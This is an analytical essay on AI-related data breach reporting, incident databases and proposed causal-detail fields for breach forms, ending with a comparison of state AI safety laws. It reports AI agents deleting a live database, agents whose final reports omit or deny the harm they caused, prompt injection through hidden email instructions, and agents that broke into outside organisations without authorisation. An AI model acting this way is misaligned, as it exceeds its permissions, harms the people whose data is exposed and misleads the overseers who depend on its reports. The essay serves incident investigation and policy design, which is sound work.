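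Press attention also changes over time. When the public becomes more interested in AI, volunteers submit more incidents, but familiar failures gradually stop being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that the second effect is much stronger, so the AI Incident Database would increasingly undercount failures. Breach filings have the advantage of not depending on press attention. If a regional insurer's AI agent leaks the medical records of 600 Californians, the insurer has to notify the state even if no newspaper covers the leak.

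Incidents are no easier to count in the press-based databases than in the filings. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count a lawsuit filed months after a death as a new incident. Researchers also disagree about whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many, a more basic question that Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

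Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to two volunteer databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and report that each reviews submissions before publishing them. Maine published the fake VRChat notice without such a review. The databases can still repeat errors from official sources. The fake notice led to coverage in several national media outlets, according to CPO Magazine's *VRChat Data Breach Notice Posted to Maine Government Website*. If a volunteer had submitted one of those articles, an editor would have seen a respectable publication citing a state government.

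#### What the filings add

Breach filings carry legal liability and give dates and numbers of people affected, all of which news reports often lack. The liability is probably the most valuable of these. Accounts in the press-based databases seldom come from the organisation responsible, and a journalist may have only one side of the story. A genuine filing is the organisation's own admission that a breach occurred, and an organisation has little reason to invent a breach. Liability is less useful for learning why the breach happened, since lawyers may advise a company to write as little as possible.

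Breach dates are missing from the notification data about as often as start dates are missing from press-based databases. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had no breach date for 46% of the events reported in 2025, although some states require both the date of the breach and the date of its discovery. Allmendinger and colleagues found no start date for 865 (46%) of the 1,901 incidents they studied in press-based databases. A researcher who needs dates would do better to use only filings from the states that require them.

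The number of people affected is useful for studying a single breach, because a filing can give an exact figure where a news story mentions only "customers". Totals are less useful because one breach can dominate them. Filings from 2025 added up to 375 million people, but the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, accounted for 192.7 million of them.

Filings and press reports have different weaknesses, but combining them to estimate the total number of leaks would give too low a figure. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose filings recorded nine data leaks by AI systems, the press recorded 50, and three appeared in both. The same method would give 9 × 50 ÷ 3, or 150 leaks in all. But it assumes that appearing in one source makes a leak no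 more likely to appear in the other. Reporters read the breach portals, so the overlap would be too large, which lowers the estimate. The estimate would also omit every leak that had no chance of reaching either source.

### Which inferences are safe

One genuine, detailed filing is enough to show that a kind of failure occurs. If a pharmacy notified its customers that its chatbot had shown their prescriptions to strangers, the notice would show that case B is not hypothetical. But the filing needs to describe what the system did, and CB Financial's did not.

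After removing duplicates, hoaxes and cases where AI was merely involved, a researcher can also use the number of remaining filings as a minimum for the true number of failures. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases this way in their estimates. With so few informative filings, the minimum will be very low, and it doesn't show how much higher the true number is. A search that finds nothing, like the one for cases B and C, supports even less.

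The filings cannot establish failure rates because there is no count of the AI systems in use. They are better evidence of trends, because a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with another. If 0.9% of failures produced a recognisable filing every year, twice as many filings would mean twice as many failures. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they compare periods, and it is sound as long as the bias is stable.

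The filings are not a reliable guide to trends in AI failures at present, because California has set new deadlines, Maine has closed its public database, and organisations are stating the causes of breaches less often. If Washington's legislature adopts the attorney general's recommendation on AI agents, more notices there will probably mention them, whether or not the agents behave any worse. A researcher might find a usable trend within a single state over a period when its law, notification form and publishing practices stayed the same, but organisations' willingness to mention AI could still change during that period.

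Ranking companies is the least safe use of the filings. A large company has more customers, so its failures exceed the reporting thresholds more often. A vendor's failure may appear only under its clients' names, and many banks do not appear in state records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that AI companies that invest more in finding misuse of their platforms report more of it, and the same should hold for breaches. A hospital that logged every file its AI agent opened and honestly reported what it found would look worse in a ranking than one that kept no logs.

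## What a useful account of an AI system's failure would contain

A hospital with good logs can at least explain what its agent did. The explanation will help others only if it identifies something a hospital, vendor or regulator could change, which a statement like "an AI tool was used" does not do.

### Immediate causes, contributing factors and root causes

Safety investigators separate causes by how close they are to the accident. *Investigation*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, defines the immediate cause as the unsafe act or condition that set off the event. If a vehicle hits a pipe and the pipe leaks, the immediate cause is the impact. The impact may in turn have been caused by an untrained driver, poor maintenance or a badly placed pipe.

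The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would have been less serious. A factor also counts if another contributing factor would probably not have existed without it. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* defines "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66%.

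HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* describes a root cause as the failing "from which all other causes or failings spring", and adds that such failings generally lie in management, planning or organisation. Investigators must partly use their judgment to decide when to stop looking for deeper causes, since they can always ask what led to the bad planning.

In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on Replit deleted a live database. The immediate cause was the agent's commands. According to reports of the incident, one contributing factor was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. The root cause would be whatever decision, or lack of one, left them sharing it.

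Experiments can test whether a factor contributed to a failure. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, nearly all with a control version designed to remove only the reported cause. In their version of the Replit incident, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead of the shared one, the records survived all 15 sessions. The shared database therefore meets ATSB's test for a contributing factor, at least for agents built on those models.

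"An AI tool was used" establishes only that AI was involved. In case D the statement fails ATSB's test, because the theft did not depend on AI. In case C it passes, because without the agent nobody would have emailed the payroll records, but it is as uninformative as "there was a vehicle on the site" is about the broken pipe. It doesn't describe what went wrong, and the only remedy it suggests is removing the agent. It may also lead readers to the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues mention a headline that attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, when the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error.

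More exactly, causal detail about AI is information that identifies something an AI system did, or something about its design, inputs, permissions or supervision, without which the breach would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. An example is "The agent's login could open the payroll folder." "The vendor stored its keys where a thief could read them" is also causal detail, but it isn't about AI, even if the vendor sells an AI assistant.

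### Where the causes of an agent's failure may lie

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three classes.

System factors come from how people built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data, human feedback, training methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the ordinary software that passes text and commands between the model and its tools).

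Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the system. The task may be vague or conflict with other instructions, the agent may have more tools than it needs, or it may read a web page that contains planted instructions.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. For example, a coding agent adding card payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

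A single incident usually has causes in more than one class. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends out private data, the scaffolding failed to filter the page, the page was malicious, and the agent treated the page's text as a command. Each cause suggests a different repair, often by a different company. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are not sharp, but for choosing a repair, listing a cause matters more than classifying it correctly.

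To find out which causes apply, an investigator needs three sorts of evidence:

- **activity logs**: everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including any reasoning the model wrote out before acting
- **system details**: the exact version, its settings and recent changes, and in serious cases access to the system itself so that investigators can rerun the incident
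- **tool information**: which tools the agent had, what they let it reach, how it got access, and any errors they returned

In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, tool information helps only with contextual factors, while the model's written reasoning and the record of its actions help with all three classes. A company that keeps only its mail server's records may learn what its agent sent but not why the agent sent it.

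Public information did not fully explain the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues could tell from it that an email with hidden instructions had got past the filters, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish those instructions from its user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

### The 2026 report form

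Sidhu and colleagues turn similar ideas into a form. The reporter first describes what the system observably did or failed to do, without explaining the cause. This order is sensible because a later investigator can reject the explanation and keep the observation.

The form repeats its next part for each AI system that may have contributed. It asks for:

- the system's role in the incident, as the main contributor or a lesser one
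- the model's name and version
- the intended use and the actual use
- the level of autonomy and the connections to outside tools
- known limitations and safeguards
- interactions with other systems

Last, the reporter describes the suspected factors in words and ticks them on a list that covers the data, the model, the system, the deployment, users' behaviour, organisational context, gaps in governance, and external factors. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer. The reporter can file initial, follow-up and final reports under one reference number, and can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

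The form has two weaknesses when used for breaches. Its choices for intended use include facial recognition and medical diagnosis, but an agent that sorts support requests would have to go under "Other". The form also marks intended use with an asterisk, presumably to show that an answer is required, but leaves actual use unmarked. A reader needs both answers to tell whether an AI system failed or was only involved in the breach.

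It also contains little about permissions, which matter a great deal in case C. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report about a compromised agent should document. The list separates the tools an agent could use from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it had at the time. An agent that writes faulty code for a person to approve differs from one that runs the code itself, even if the model is the same. The list also includes whose identity the agent was using, since it may act with a particular employee's permissions or through its own account.

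### Seven fields for a breach form

A breach form could not include all of this. Pustozerova and colleagues' list includes every message and every word of the model's reasoning, which in a data breach would contain the leaked records. They distinguish the evidence an organisation should log from the information it should disclose, and a short form needs only the information to be disclosed.

The table reduces the two proposals to seven fields. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system, the vendor is the one that sold it, and the developer is the one that trained the model. One company may be all three. The timings are rough judgments, because nobody has measured them.

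| Field | Who would hold the information | When it could be known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system's part: it acted, gave an output, received data, gave an attacker access, or helped an attacker | Usually the deployer | Usually by the first notice |
| 2. Product, model and version | Deployer for the product; vendor or developer for the version | The product at once, the version within days |
| 3. Intended task and limits | Deployer | Before the incident, if anyone wrote them down |
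| 4. What the system did | Deployer for its own files and email; vendor for the agent's steps | Days or weeks, if the logs survive |
| 5. Access and autonomy: what the login could reach, and what needed a person's approval | Deployer | Within days |
| 6. Inputs that may have steered the system | Deployer for its documents; vendor or developer for the full text the model received | Weeks |
| 7. Contributing factors, each marked confirmed, suspected or unknown | All three | Suspicions early; confirmation after weeks or months, or never |

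The first field alone would separate most of the six test cases. A chatbot received data in case A, a stolen connection gave an attacker access in case D, and a model helped an attacker in case E. Fields 3 and 4 together show whether an AI failure occurred. Field 7 needs room for free text because some causes are too specific for any list. Wang and colleagues could not at first reproduce 51 of their rebuilt incidents, and 11 of those needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the chat window displays images. Reports also rarely give the model's version or the text it read just before the harmful step.

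In case F, most of the entries would have to come from whoever ran the agent. For example, in one set of test incidents, Anthropic had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The organisations that Claude reached could not have learned this from their own logs. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a group that evaluates AI models, transcripts and access to its staff for an independent investigation.

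Notices often come months after a breach, so the agent's logs needed for fields 4 and 6 may be deleted before anyone writes one. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Where the EU AI Act's logging rules apply, they require logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify what the logs must record about tools or about who delegated a task to whom.

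### Case C, reported twice

Suppose the employer in case C writes to the 30 people whose payroll records its agent emailed out. An ordinary notice might read:

> On 4 March we became aware of suspicious activity on our network. We investigated and found unauthorised access to certain payroll records, including your name and Social Security number. We have secured the account involved and have no evidence that anyone has misused your information.

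All of this could be true, but the obvious lesson would be to change passwords, which would have done nothing to stop the agent.

Here is the same incident with the seven fields filled in. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. The system's part | Our AI agent opened 5,000 payroll records and emailed 30 of them to a former contractor |
| 2. Product, model and version | The product's name, and the model version from the vendor's log |
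| 3. Intended task and limits | To sort support requests and answer simple ones; its instructions did not mention payroll |
| 4. What the system did | Searched a shared drive for the contractor's name, opened the payroll folder, and attached a list of 30 people to its reply |
| 5. Access and autonomy | Used a login copied from a manager's account, which could read the payroll folder; could send email without approval |
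| 6. Inputs | The contractor's email about a late payment, which contained no hidden instructions |
| 7. Contributing factors | Login wider than the task required (confirmed); no check on outgoing attachments (confirmed); a vendor update two days earlier that changed how the agent searches files (suspected); why the model attached the whole list (unknown) |

A reader who runs a similar agent can now compare remedies. Giving the agent a narrower login would have kept it out of all 5,000 records. Requiring a person to approve outgoing email might have stopped the 30 records from being sent, but the agent would still have read the rest. A filter for planted instructions would not have helped, because there were none. If field 6 had recorded hidden text in the contractor's email, the filter would be a higher priority, and the employer might also want to call the police.

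Wang and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well such remedies work. In their rebuilt incidents, the five models caused no harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions. But one model finished a smaller share of its tasks under confirmation, 7 of 27 compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. The simulated user approved only what the task called for, whereas a busy employee might approve anything. Limits built into the tools, such as narrower logins and lists of permitted actions, cut harm to between 2% and 5% of sessions.

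Adding "do not open payroll files" to the agent's instructions is the easiest remedy, but it looks much weaker. In a set of incidents that the models repeated especially often, harm occurred in 85–98% of sessions, and restating an existing rule in the user's message only reduced this to 67–80%. A warning in the tools' output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better. It reduced harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but harm still occurred in up to 62% of sessions with the other models. Switching to another model may not help much either, since differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75%. These results come from simulations, so the percentages may not carry over to a real payroll system, though the ranking of the remedies is plausible.

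The suspected vendor update calls for a different response because, if it did contribute, every other client of the vendor has the same problem and the vendor has to fix it. The employer cannot determine this alone, but if it names the product and version, other clients can check their own logs.

### What full logs may not explain

The last entry in the table, why the model attached the whole list, might stay "unknown" however long the investigation lasted. A log records the text a model received and the text it produced, but nobody can yet reliably translate the very large calculation between them into reasons. Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined badly, as Ezell and colleagues recount.

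Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This is often useful evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the process that led to the action. An agent's later account of what it did is less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. An employer that asked its agent what had happened and copied the answer into a breach form could easily mislead anyone who read it.

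Rerunning the incident is more reliable. Wang and colleagues stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again. They did this several times with nothing changed and several times with one change, such as a warning or a less pressing request. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by at least half, and in 62 of those more than one did, so there was no single cause to report. In another 42, the model kept taking the harmful step even when shown a warning. Another 14 were slips that the model seldom repeated, and the fullest explanation available for these may be that the model occasionally makes them.

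This method identifies what would have prevented the harm, which is the question in ATSB's test and usually what a reader needs. It does not show what the model was "trying" to do, which people sometimes also want to know. During a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Although AISI ran the test itself, its researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

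Sometimes explaining a failure requires examining the software around the model. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes a research assistant that gave a user false information. Using the ordinary logs, an analyst could rule out that the model had made the information up or taken it from a doctored web page. The remaining explanation was tampering with the assistant's stored documents. To find where the bad material could have entered, the analyst had to examine the program's source code, starting from 1,895 possible entry points. An employer that buys its agent from a vendor would rarely have that code.

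The root cause is likely to be missing from the logs because they don't record why an organisation set the agent up as it did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that investigators look past the technical failure to the choices an organisation made when it deployed the agent, as aviation investigators do with maintenance schedules and training. In case C, the log would show that the agent used a manager's login, but an investigator would have to ask the people who set it up why nobody had given it one with less access.

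## Whether reporting rules should require causal detail about AI

In the United States, an employer whose AI agent leaks payroll records generally has no duty to find out why the agent had a manager's login, or to tell anyone if it does find out. The argument for creating such a duty has five premises:

1. Causal detail about AI would help prevent failures.
2. Present filings do not supply it.
3. Organisations can establish it in time.
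4. No other channel would collect it better.
5. The gain outweighs the cost.

A premise can hold for some incidents and fail for others, and several of these do.

### Evidence that disclosure changes conduct

The best evidence comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that own American mines to include their safety records in their SEC filings. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared those companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. The rule reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. It also reduced labour productivity by about 0.9%. Mine operators report injuries themselves and could have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations, so concealment alone is unlikely to explain both declines.

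The safety records were already public, so the filings gave investors no new facts. Christensen and colleagues think the rule probably worked by making people more aware of safety problems.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied breach laws themselves in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using federal data from 2002 to 2009, when states were adopting these laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Some people who received notification letters may have protected themselves, and some companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send them.

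Neither study tested the effect of causal detail. The mining companies had to list violations, penalties and deaths but not explain them, and breach letters seldom explain much. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the benefit comes from publicity, and that a list of companies whose AI systems had leaked data would do as much good as an account of the causes.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite a more relevant example from AI, in which published information showed companies what to repair. An audit publicly identified gaps in the error rates of commercial AI systems, and the providers then narrowed those gaps. But they attribute two other changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure itself. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after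 a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

Causal detail, unlike publicity, is meant to help organisations that have not yet had a breach avoid one. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect extensive data on accidents and near misses for this reason. But Sidhu and colleagues stress that incident reports reduce risk only if someone analyses them. Causal detail would plausibly prevent some AI failures, but the main reason to think so is that other industries rely on it. The studies of mines and identity theft don't confirm that it would.

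### What present filings leave out

The premise about current filings is the easiest to accept, at least for the United States, where few breach letters explain the cause. The most detailed accounts, such as Cloudflare's, are voluntary.

The premise is weaker in Europe, where some duties already require a root cause and outsiders mainly need access to the reports.

### Deadlines and staged reports

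Reporting deadlines range from a few days to about a month, so organisations often have to report before they know what happened. In a few days, the employer in case C could probably find out what the agent's login could reach, but not whether the vendor's update had contributed. If a rule required a root cause in the first report, many companies would guess.

Staged reports, which the European Commission's draft form already uses, solve most of this problem. Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsettled how much causal detail a first report should include, and they warn that open-ended questions without guidance may produce uninformative answers.

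One possible schedule would require the first notice to state the system's part in the breach, the product and its permissions. An account of what the system did would be due 30 days later, and the contributing factors after 90 days. Organizations could answer "unknown" at every stage. These periods are illustrative, but they fit the rough timings given earlier for the seven fields.

A staged system would also need a separate deadline for the final report, because companies may otherwise never send one. The duty to preserve logs must begin when the organisation discovers the incident, since a developer may delete the relevant text after 30 days. If a vendor holds the records, the rules must require it to share the relevant parts with its client, because otherwise the client could honestly answer "unknown" in every report.

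With these additions, most organisations could establish what their system did and what it had access to. A sensible rule would not require them to explain why the model made a particular choice, because they could not always find out.

### Laws written for AI incidents

A law designed for AI incidents might be a better way to collect causal detail about AI than breach notifications. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of "frontier" models to report certain incidents to the state. In New York, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

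| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any developer of a frontier model | The same |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Required detail on cause | None listed | None listed |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
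| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Reports filed | No public count | None due yet |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following, and New York's final version adopts the same definition, as Sidhu and colleagues explain:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results
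- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The threshold for "catastrophic" is very high. New York's definition refers to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

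#### What the reports contain

The California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists four items that go in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. New York's list is the same, according to IRMI, an insurance information service. A developer could explain the cause in its short statement but doesn't have to. The item on internal use would at least separate incidents that began inside the developer from those that began with a customer.

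The omission makes sense because the legislature wanted prompt warnings, which need not include a root cause. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators justify the reports as a way to keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks".

Outsiders will learn little from these reports because California exempts them from its public records law, as Sidley confirms. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency services office to report each year to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first report due on 1 January 2027. The public cannot yet tell whether developers have filed any reports.

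New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A first violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported. Members of the public, including victims, will also be able to report incidents without waiting for the developer. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

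#### What the laws miss

State officials said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these events triggered the law. A model can break into another company and read its data without killing or injuring anyone.

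On the facts given, neither law would require a report of any of the six test cases. The insurer, shop, employer and hospital do not develop frontier models, so they would have no duty to report even if their AI systems caused serious harm. In case F the agent's operator might be a frontier developer, but nobody was hurt. Case E would probably not be reportable under either law even if a patient died, because a developer does not lose control of a model when a criminal uses it as intended, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

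Several proposals would widen these duties. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In November, a California government report recommended expanding incident reporting, setting mandatory safety standards and creating a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York's financial regulator can consider further reporting or publication requirements without a new law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

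*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, supports the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. That information could well include causes. But even a much broader SB 53 would miss cases B and C if it still applied only to developers.

No equivalent federal duty existed in September 2026, when 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish federal oversight of AI, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans*. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had the federal standards agency work towards voluntary reporting of AI incidents, but it did not become law. President Trump has instead set out a self-regulatory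 safety framework, which companies were beginning to adopt in early October, Duball reports. If a federal reporting standard emerges, New York's new office can accept it in place of the state's own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This would spare developers a duplicate report.

The premise that no other channel would do better therefore depends on who ran the system. A frontier developer has the transcripts and the model, so a law aimed at developers is the better channel for case F, if its threshold is lowered. For the shop's chatbot and the employer's agent, breach notification is usually the only American legal duty that could get the responsible organisation to explain what happened.

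### Objections about cost

#### Lawsuits

A company that explains its own failure gives other people material for a lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September, had served a subpoena by early October, and sued in November, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The disclosure may not have caused the suit, since Hugging Face had published its own account and investigators might have traced the agent to OpenAI without help. Still, the case is likely to worry other developers, and their lawyers will probably advise them to disclose less.

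One reply is to put the analysis in a confidential annex that only the regulator sees, and to limit its use in court. Aviation offers a precedent: American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, although plaintiffs can still use the facts its investigators gather. A breach law could treat the annex the same way, and could add that filing one does not forfeit legal privilege. The drawback is that victims would lose the use of what might be the clearest account of the company's mistakes. But without protection the company might never write that account, and victims would also miss out on any safety improvements it might have led to.

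#### Help to attackers

A detailed report could also help criminals. If the employer in case C disclosed that its agent could read payroll files and send email without approval, an attacker would know what to try. The financial trade associations led by SIFMA made a similar argument about the SEC's rule.

The objection that published detail helps attackers is strong while the weakness remains open and much weaker once it is fixed. The employer can narrow the agent's login in an afternoon, after which the detail is of little use to an attacker. A flaw in a product with thousands of clients can stay exploitable for longer because some of them will repair it late, so its details belong in the annex until the vendor has released a repair. It is harder to justify withholding the product's name, since other clients need it to check their own systems. Vercel's decision to name Context.ai helped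 other clients do this.

#### The burden of compliance

Filling in the form itself would probably take little staff time nationally. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded 4,080 breach events in 2025. If 5% of them involved an AI system and each organisation spent 40 hours on the extra fields, the 204 reports would take 8,160 hours, or about four people working full-time for a year. Both the 5% and the 40 hours are invented.

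Investigating the breach could cost far more than filling in the form. A large bank has security staff, but a small clinic may have to hire specialists to find out why its scheduling assistant sent a patient's record to the wrong address. A short list of fields reduces this cost because the clinic can fill in most of them from its own settings. States could also require organizations to report contributing factors only for breaches above a certain size, though that would lose information about failures that leak one record at a time.

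Sidhu and colleagues note that broader mandatory reporting also burdens the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if staff must read each one. The Dutch authority already receives too many to examine closely. Tick-boxes help because a computer can count them.

#### Premature blame of AI

Once a form has a question about AI, some organisations will blame AI too quickly. An employer may prefer to report "our AI agent malfunctioned" rather than "we gave it a manager's password", and early reports are the ones journalists read. The field for the system's part in the incident would prevent the most basic confusion. Limiting published totals to confirmed factors would also help. This would delay the totals, but late totals are better than ones that count every stolen password at an AI company as an AI failure.

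#### Learning less in order to report less

Requiring companies to report what they know also gives them a reason to find out less. They could keep fewer logs, end an investigation once they knew whom to notify, or have their lawyers ask for spoken findings only, as some already do after breaches. Letting them answer "unknown" makes this easier.

This objection is the hardest to answer. The mining companies could not avoid citations by declining to investigate, because inspectors issued them on site. No inspector visits an employer whose agent has emailed out 30 payroll records. The rules could require an organisation that answers "unknown" to list the evidence it checked and state whether logs existed. They could also set a minimum period for keeping an agent's logs and reduce penalties for organisations that report fully. These measures would make choosing not to investigate more visible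 and more expensive, but some companies would still do it.

The benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks for a few factual fields, which take little effort to report, are mostly known early and are hard to exploit. This is much less certain for a full root-cause analysis that anyone can read, because the threat of lawsuits and the incentive to investigate less would be strongest there. A confidential analysis falls between the two, and its value depends on whether the regulator publishes what it learns. Regulators could also share confidential reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could do this for AI safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulation, and a similar arrangement might work for annexes to breach reports.

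### The options compared

Legislators could add a checkbox for AI involvement to state breach forms, require a root-cause report filed in stages, create a new Form 8-K item for AI incidents, or set up AI incident reporting separately from breach law. CB Financial's incident is a useful test of these options because the bank's filing left out so much.

Each option has some support. The Washington attorney general's recommendation on AI agents would have much the same effect as a checkbox. Ezell and colleagues recommend collecting the information a root-cause report would need. In their 2025 working paper *Governing AI through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly, Rosenblat and Moure propose reporting AI incidents on Form 8-K. Allmendinger and colleagues think this could narrow, but not close, the gap they found in securities filings. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase (2025)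 want mandatory reporting of all AI incidents and near misses, however minor.

The 8-K item faces the clearest opposition. The SEC's chairman has declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI, and the trade associations want even the existing cybersecurity item withdrawn. Separate AI reporting also has critics. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, a chief executive, warns that smaller competitors may be unable to absorb the costs of the rules OpenAI wants. Those costs come mainly from monitoring and security, not from filling in reports, so his warning applies less to a reporting duty alone.

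| Option | Supporters | Opponents or doubters | What it would have revealed about CB Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox on state breach forms | Washington's attorney general, for AI agents | Probably companies that fear being blamed for using AI | Nothing beyond the bank's Form 8-K, which already mentioned AI |
| Staged root-cause report | Ezell and colleagues; the European Commission, in its draft AI Act form | SIFMA and other associations, which object to publishing technical detail | The application's name, how the data reached it, whether it acted on its own, and what controls were missing |
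| New Form 8-K item for AI incidents | Strauss and colleagues | The SEC's chairman; SIFMA and other associations | Little, unless the item required a cause |
| Separate AI incident reporting | OpenAI and California's governor, for developers; Dixon and Frase, for all incidents | Kimura, on the cost to competitors | Nothing under SB 53 or the RAISE Act; probably the tool and the harm under Dixon and Frase's proposal |

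A yes-or-no checkbox for AI involvement would take little effort and would make AI cases searchable, which they are not now. But it wouldn't show whether the AI had failed, so CB Financial would tick the same box whether an employee had pasted records into a chatbot or an agent had sent them out. A field with five options for the AI system's role would take hardly more effort and would distinguish those two cases. It would help only if the bank had to fill in the form, and many states exempt banks.

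The staged report would reveal by far the most about this incident. It would also cost the most, and the public might see only a summary.

A new 8-K item would apply to CB Financial but to few other organisations that use AI, because most are not listed companies. If it kept the materiality test, it would also miss most failures at the largest technology companies. Without that test, investors would receive many reports about minor chatbot errors, which is hard to justify under a law meant to protect them. This option is also the least likely to be adopted, given the SEC's present direction.

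Hugging Face's case would reverse the ranking. A breach form could have recorded only that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken in. A root-cause report from Hugging Face would have covered the company's own defences but not why the agent attacked. Only a report from OpenAI could explain that, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to send one.

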